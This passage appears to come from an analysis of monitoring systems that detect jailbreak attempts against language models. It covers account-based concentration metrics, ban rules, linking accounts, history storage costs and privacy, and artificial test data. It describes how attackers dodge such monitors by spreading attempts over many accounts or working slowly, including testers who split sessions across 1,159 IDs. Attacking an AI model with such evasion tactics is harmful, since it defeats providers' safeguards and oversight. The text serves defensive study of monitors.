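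### One person on many accounts

A persistent user who keeps to one account is easy to find by counting attempts per account. If the user spreads the attempts over many accounts, the measured concentration falls, as it does when a user changes IP addresses.

In a hypothetical month, 100 people make one jailbreak attempt each, another person makes 100 attempts from one account, and a third makes 100 from 50 accounts, two from each.

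| | Counted by person | Counted by account |
|---|---|---|
| Users who tried | 102 | 151 |
| Attempts | 300 | 300 |
| Share from the two heaviest users | 67% | 34% |

If the provider bans accounts at the fifth attempt, it prevents 95 attempts by the person with one account and none by the person with 50, so the total falls to 205. The person with 50 accounts is now responsible for 49% of the attempts. Counted by account, though, the attempts look widely scattered, because the busiest account has only five, or 2% of the total.

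A ban rule can distort later measurements of how concentrated jailbreak attempts are among users. If every attempt leads to a flag and accounts close at the fifth flag, no account can have more than five attempts. If the most active accounts make up a smaller share of attempts after a company tightens its rules, heavy users may have left, or they may have spread their attempts over more accounts. The company can't tell which from counts per account.

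In an extreme example of splitting, the six testers of the online monitor spread 2,985 sessions across 1,159 user IDs. A count by ID would show more than a thousand light users averaging 2.6 sessions each, but the testers averaged about 500 each. They were trying to defeat the monitor and could create IDs freely, so this doesn't show how often real jailbreakers split their activity. Nobody seems to have published an estimate.

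Grouping similar requests can help a provider refuse those from someone with many accounts, but it doesn't show that they all came from one person, because strangers copy the same jailbreaks. If 40 accounts send the same jailbreak, the provider can reasonably refuse all 40 requests. Banning the accounts would be unfair if they belonged to 40 people who had each tried once.

A provider needs evidence beyond user IDs to link accounts to one person. Isak and Dressman suggest payment methods, device characteristics, login tokens and IP addresses, which are harder to get in large numbers than user IDs. But people share payment cards, computers and IP addresses, so these links can also mistake innocent people for a heavy user.

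### Keeping histories of harmless users

For a list of 200 components, a record like Magnet's would need only 25 bytes per user, or 2.5 gigabytes for 100 million users. Running the language model that reads every session takes most of the resources. Still, reading each session once takes much less computation than rereading a user's whole history whenever a new message arrives. With 1,000 messages, rereading means processing 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 messages instead of 1,000. Pramod and colleagues warn about this kind of growth in their analysis of monitoring costs.

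The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. Magnet could delete the conversations and keep only the ones and zeros, which would reveal less about the user. But then a reviewer couldn't check whether a component was really there, and a user who appealed couldn't show that the model had misread a reply. Magnet also keeps each component permanently, so an answer from years ago could still contribute to a flag.

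The online monitor has to store text because the model in step 4 reads excerpts from earlier conversations. If a harmless person's conversation is similar to a stranger's, their words can become evidence in a decision about that stranger. Storing text for less time would limit this, but it would also help attackers who work slowly.

Zhang and colleagues warn that stored logs may expose sensitive information to administrators and other outsiders even if the chatbot never reveals it. They recommend checking how much of this information the system removes before storage and recording who opens the logs. Pramod and colleagues describe monitoring as surveillance of users and treat false alarms as an ethical problem.

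### Tests without real traffic

All the attacks in these tests were artificial. Language models carried out the attacks used to test Magnet. In the main test of the online monitor, one model split up the tasks and others worked on the parts. Real attackers may leave clearer traces, such as reused text, or they may be more careful.

The harmless data may matter even more, because they determine the false alarm rate. The online monitor's harmless data came from collections of coding-agent and web-browsing sessions, which probably include few novelists asking about poison or people who repeat one story for months. In Azarafrooz's test, the ranked store of 50 entries caused no false alarms on 14 plainly harmless histories, but three on 14 other harmless histories that resembled attacks. A provider with many harmless users whose histories resemble attacks could have far more false alarms than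 the published rates suggest.

WildChat contains real conversations, but most of its IP addresses have too few to show what happens to a harmless user with 1,000 sessions.

AI companies could test both designs on their long account histories without publishing any conversations. They could measure false alarms fairly well by having people review a sample of flagged accounts. Measuring how many attacks a monitor misses would be much harder, because a company doesn't know about the split-up attacks it has never detected.
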